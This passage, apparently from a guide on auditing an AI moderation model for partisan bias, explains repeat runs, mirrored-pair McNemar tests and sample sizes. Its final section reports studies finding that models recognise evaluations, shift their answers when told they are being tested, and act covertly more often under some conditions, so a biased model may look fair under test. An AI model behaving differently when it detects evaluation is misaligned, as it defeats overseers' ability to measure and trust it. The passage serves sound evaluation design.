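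The five repeats are needed because a model can give different verdicts on identical input. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a model at temperature zero to classify add-ons for AI agents as safe or unsafe. In a check on 200 of them, 9.0% of the verdicts varied between prompt wordings, but 5.5% varied between runs of the same prompt. The 9.0% figure alone would therefore overstate the effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each altered question once and acknowledge that their estimate of the effect of wording is an upper limit because it includes this run-to-run variation.

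With five repeats, the tester can separate the two by comparing runs in pairs. For each post, the tester calculates how often a run under one wording disagrees with a run under another, then subtracts how often two runs under the same wording disagree. Here is the calculation for three posts:

| Removals, wording A | Removals, wording B | Disagreement between wordings | Disagreement within a wording | Difference |
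|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 68% | 40% | +28 points |
| 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 48% | 60% | −12 points |

In the second row, there are 25 ways to pair a run under wording A with one under wording B, and the verdicts differ in 17 of them, or 68%. Within each wording there are 10 possible pairs of runs, and the verdicts differ in 4 of them, or 40%. The negative figure in the last row is due to chance, because there are only five runs under each wording. Such errors cancel out when the tester averages over many posts. With enough runs, the difference for each post approaches (*p* − *q*)², where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of removal under the two wordings. It is zero only if the wording doesn't affect the probability of removal.

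The same subtraction gives the effect of political side or model version, as long as everything else stays fixed. The tester should calculate the effect of side separately for each version, because an update can change how the model treats one party without changing the overall removal rate.

Repeats can't make up for having too few posts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the uncertainty in a test score into two parts:

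total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance comes from a model answering the same question differently on different runs, and averaging five runs cuts it to a fifth. Repeating the questions doesn't reduce data variance, which comes from the choice of questions. The protocol makes 18,000 calls but has only 100 contested posts. If the verdict changes on 25% of those posts under a new wording, the margin of error is about 8 points either way.

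Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the data variance, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. It doesn't reduce the prediction variance, so the tester still needs to average repeated runs. Wang calculates that on a coding test with 164 questions, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable if the tester compares only their averages. If the tester compares them question by question and averages repeated runs, 2 to 4 points can be enough. These figures come from tests with right answers, so a platform should measure the noise in its own verdicts.

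### A worked test of mirrored pairs

To find out whether a model favours one party, the tester can look at the mirrored pairs on which its verdicts differ. Suppose a platform runs 1,000 pairs and gets these results:

| | Removes attack on Southern voters | Keeps attack on Southern voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes attack on Northern voters | 310 | 60 | 370 |
| Keeps attack on Northern voters | 30 | 600 | 630 |
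| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

The model treats both versions alike in 910 pairs, so those pairs don't reveal which party it favours. In the other 90, it removes only the attack on Northern voters 60 times and only the attack on Southern voters 30 times. If it favoured neither party, either result would be equally likely in each of these 90 pairs, as in 90 tosses of a fair coin.

McNemar's test measures how surprising the split is. Its statistic is the square of the difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

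(60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 900 ÷ 90 = 10

A statistic of 10 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002, so a model with no lean would produce a split at least this uneven about twice in every 1,000 such tests. This approximation is less reliable when few pairs differ. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-*p* version of the test as a compromise between exact methods, which are too cautious, and approximations that often produce too many false alarms.

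The p-value doesn't measure the size of the bias. The model removes 37% of attacks on Northern voters and 34% of attacks on Southern voters, a net gap of 3 points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 5 points). It treats 90 pairs, or 9%, unequally, removing one attack and keeping the other. If those pairs had split 45 to 45, McNemar's statistic would have been zero, but the model would have treated just as many pairs unequally. A platform should therefore publish both the net gap and the share of pairs treated unequally.

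Some of the 90 differences may be repeat noise, but noise should favour each side about equally, so it can't easily explain a split of 60 to 30. To reduce the noise, the tester can run each post several times and use the majority verdict. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) did this with three runs when comparing prompts for sorting software bug reports and requests. It used McNemar's test to compare three pairs of prompts on each of six models. With 18 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. A platform that tests every wording, version and pair of parties needs to make the same correction.

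The 300 posts in the protocol may be too few for this test. At the same rates, 18 pairs would go one way and 9 the other, which gives a statistic of 3 and a p-value of about 0.08. Most testers would report no significant bias even though the gap is still 3 points. With two repeats instead of five, the same 18,000 calls would cover 750 posts, and the statistic would be about 7.5 at those rates. Counting five runs of each of 200 pairs as 1,000 pairs would be a mistake, because McNemar's test assumes the pairs are independent. For the same reason, 1,000 pairs built from ten sentence templates provide much less evidence than 1,000 pairs written separately.

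A clear result doesn't show which verdicts were wrong. The model may be removing too many attacks on Northern voters or too few on Southern voters, and the only way to tell is to check the verdicts against the policy. The test also doesn't predict how many posts the model will remove from each party's supporters, because that depends on what they write.

### When a model recognises the test

All of these tests assume that the model treats test posts like any others. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from evaluations and real use and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would have ranked the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues didn't test whether models notice evaluations without being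 asked, or whether they act differently when they do.

Other experiments suggest that models can answer differently when they recognise a test. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and most models' estimates leaned that way. When the researchers added a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation, the lean shrank for almost every model and nearly disappeared for Claude Opus 4.7. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which models behaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about their situation. If partisan bias works the same way, a model that recognises a mirrored-pair test will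 look fairer than it is.

Telling a model that someone will check its work can also make it less reliable. When Wang and Song warned that experts would check the labels and that inaccurate annotators would be removed from the project, answers from memory became more common by 8.7 percentage points.

A moderation model has fewer clues than a chatbot that it is being tested. The platform can use the same instructions and policy in a test as in daily work, so only the post can reveal the test. "Northern Party voters are a disease" probably would, since no such party exists, which is another drawback of invented parties. Real posts with small edits are harder to recognize as tests, especially if the platform mixes them into the ordinary queue and submits the two posts in each pair at different times.

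The platform can check how recognisable its test posts are by mixing them with ordinary posts and asking the model which ones are tests. It should ask in several ways, because Li and colleagues found that questions which work well on one model can do little better than chance on another. If the model can identify the test posts, the platform should rewrite them before relying on a result that shows no bias.
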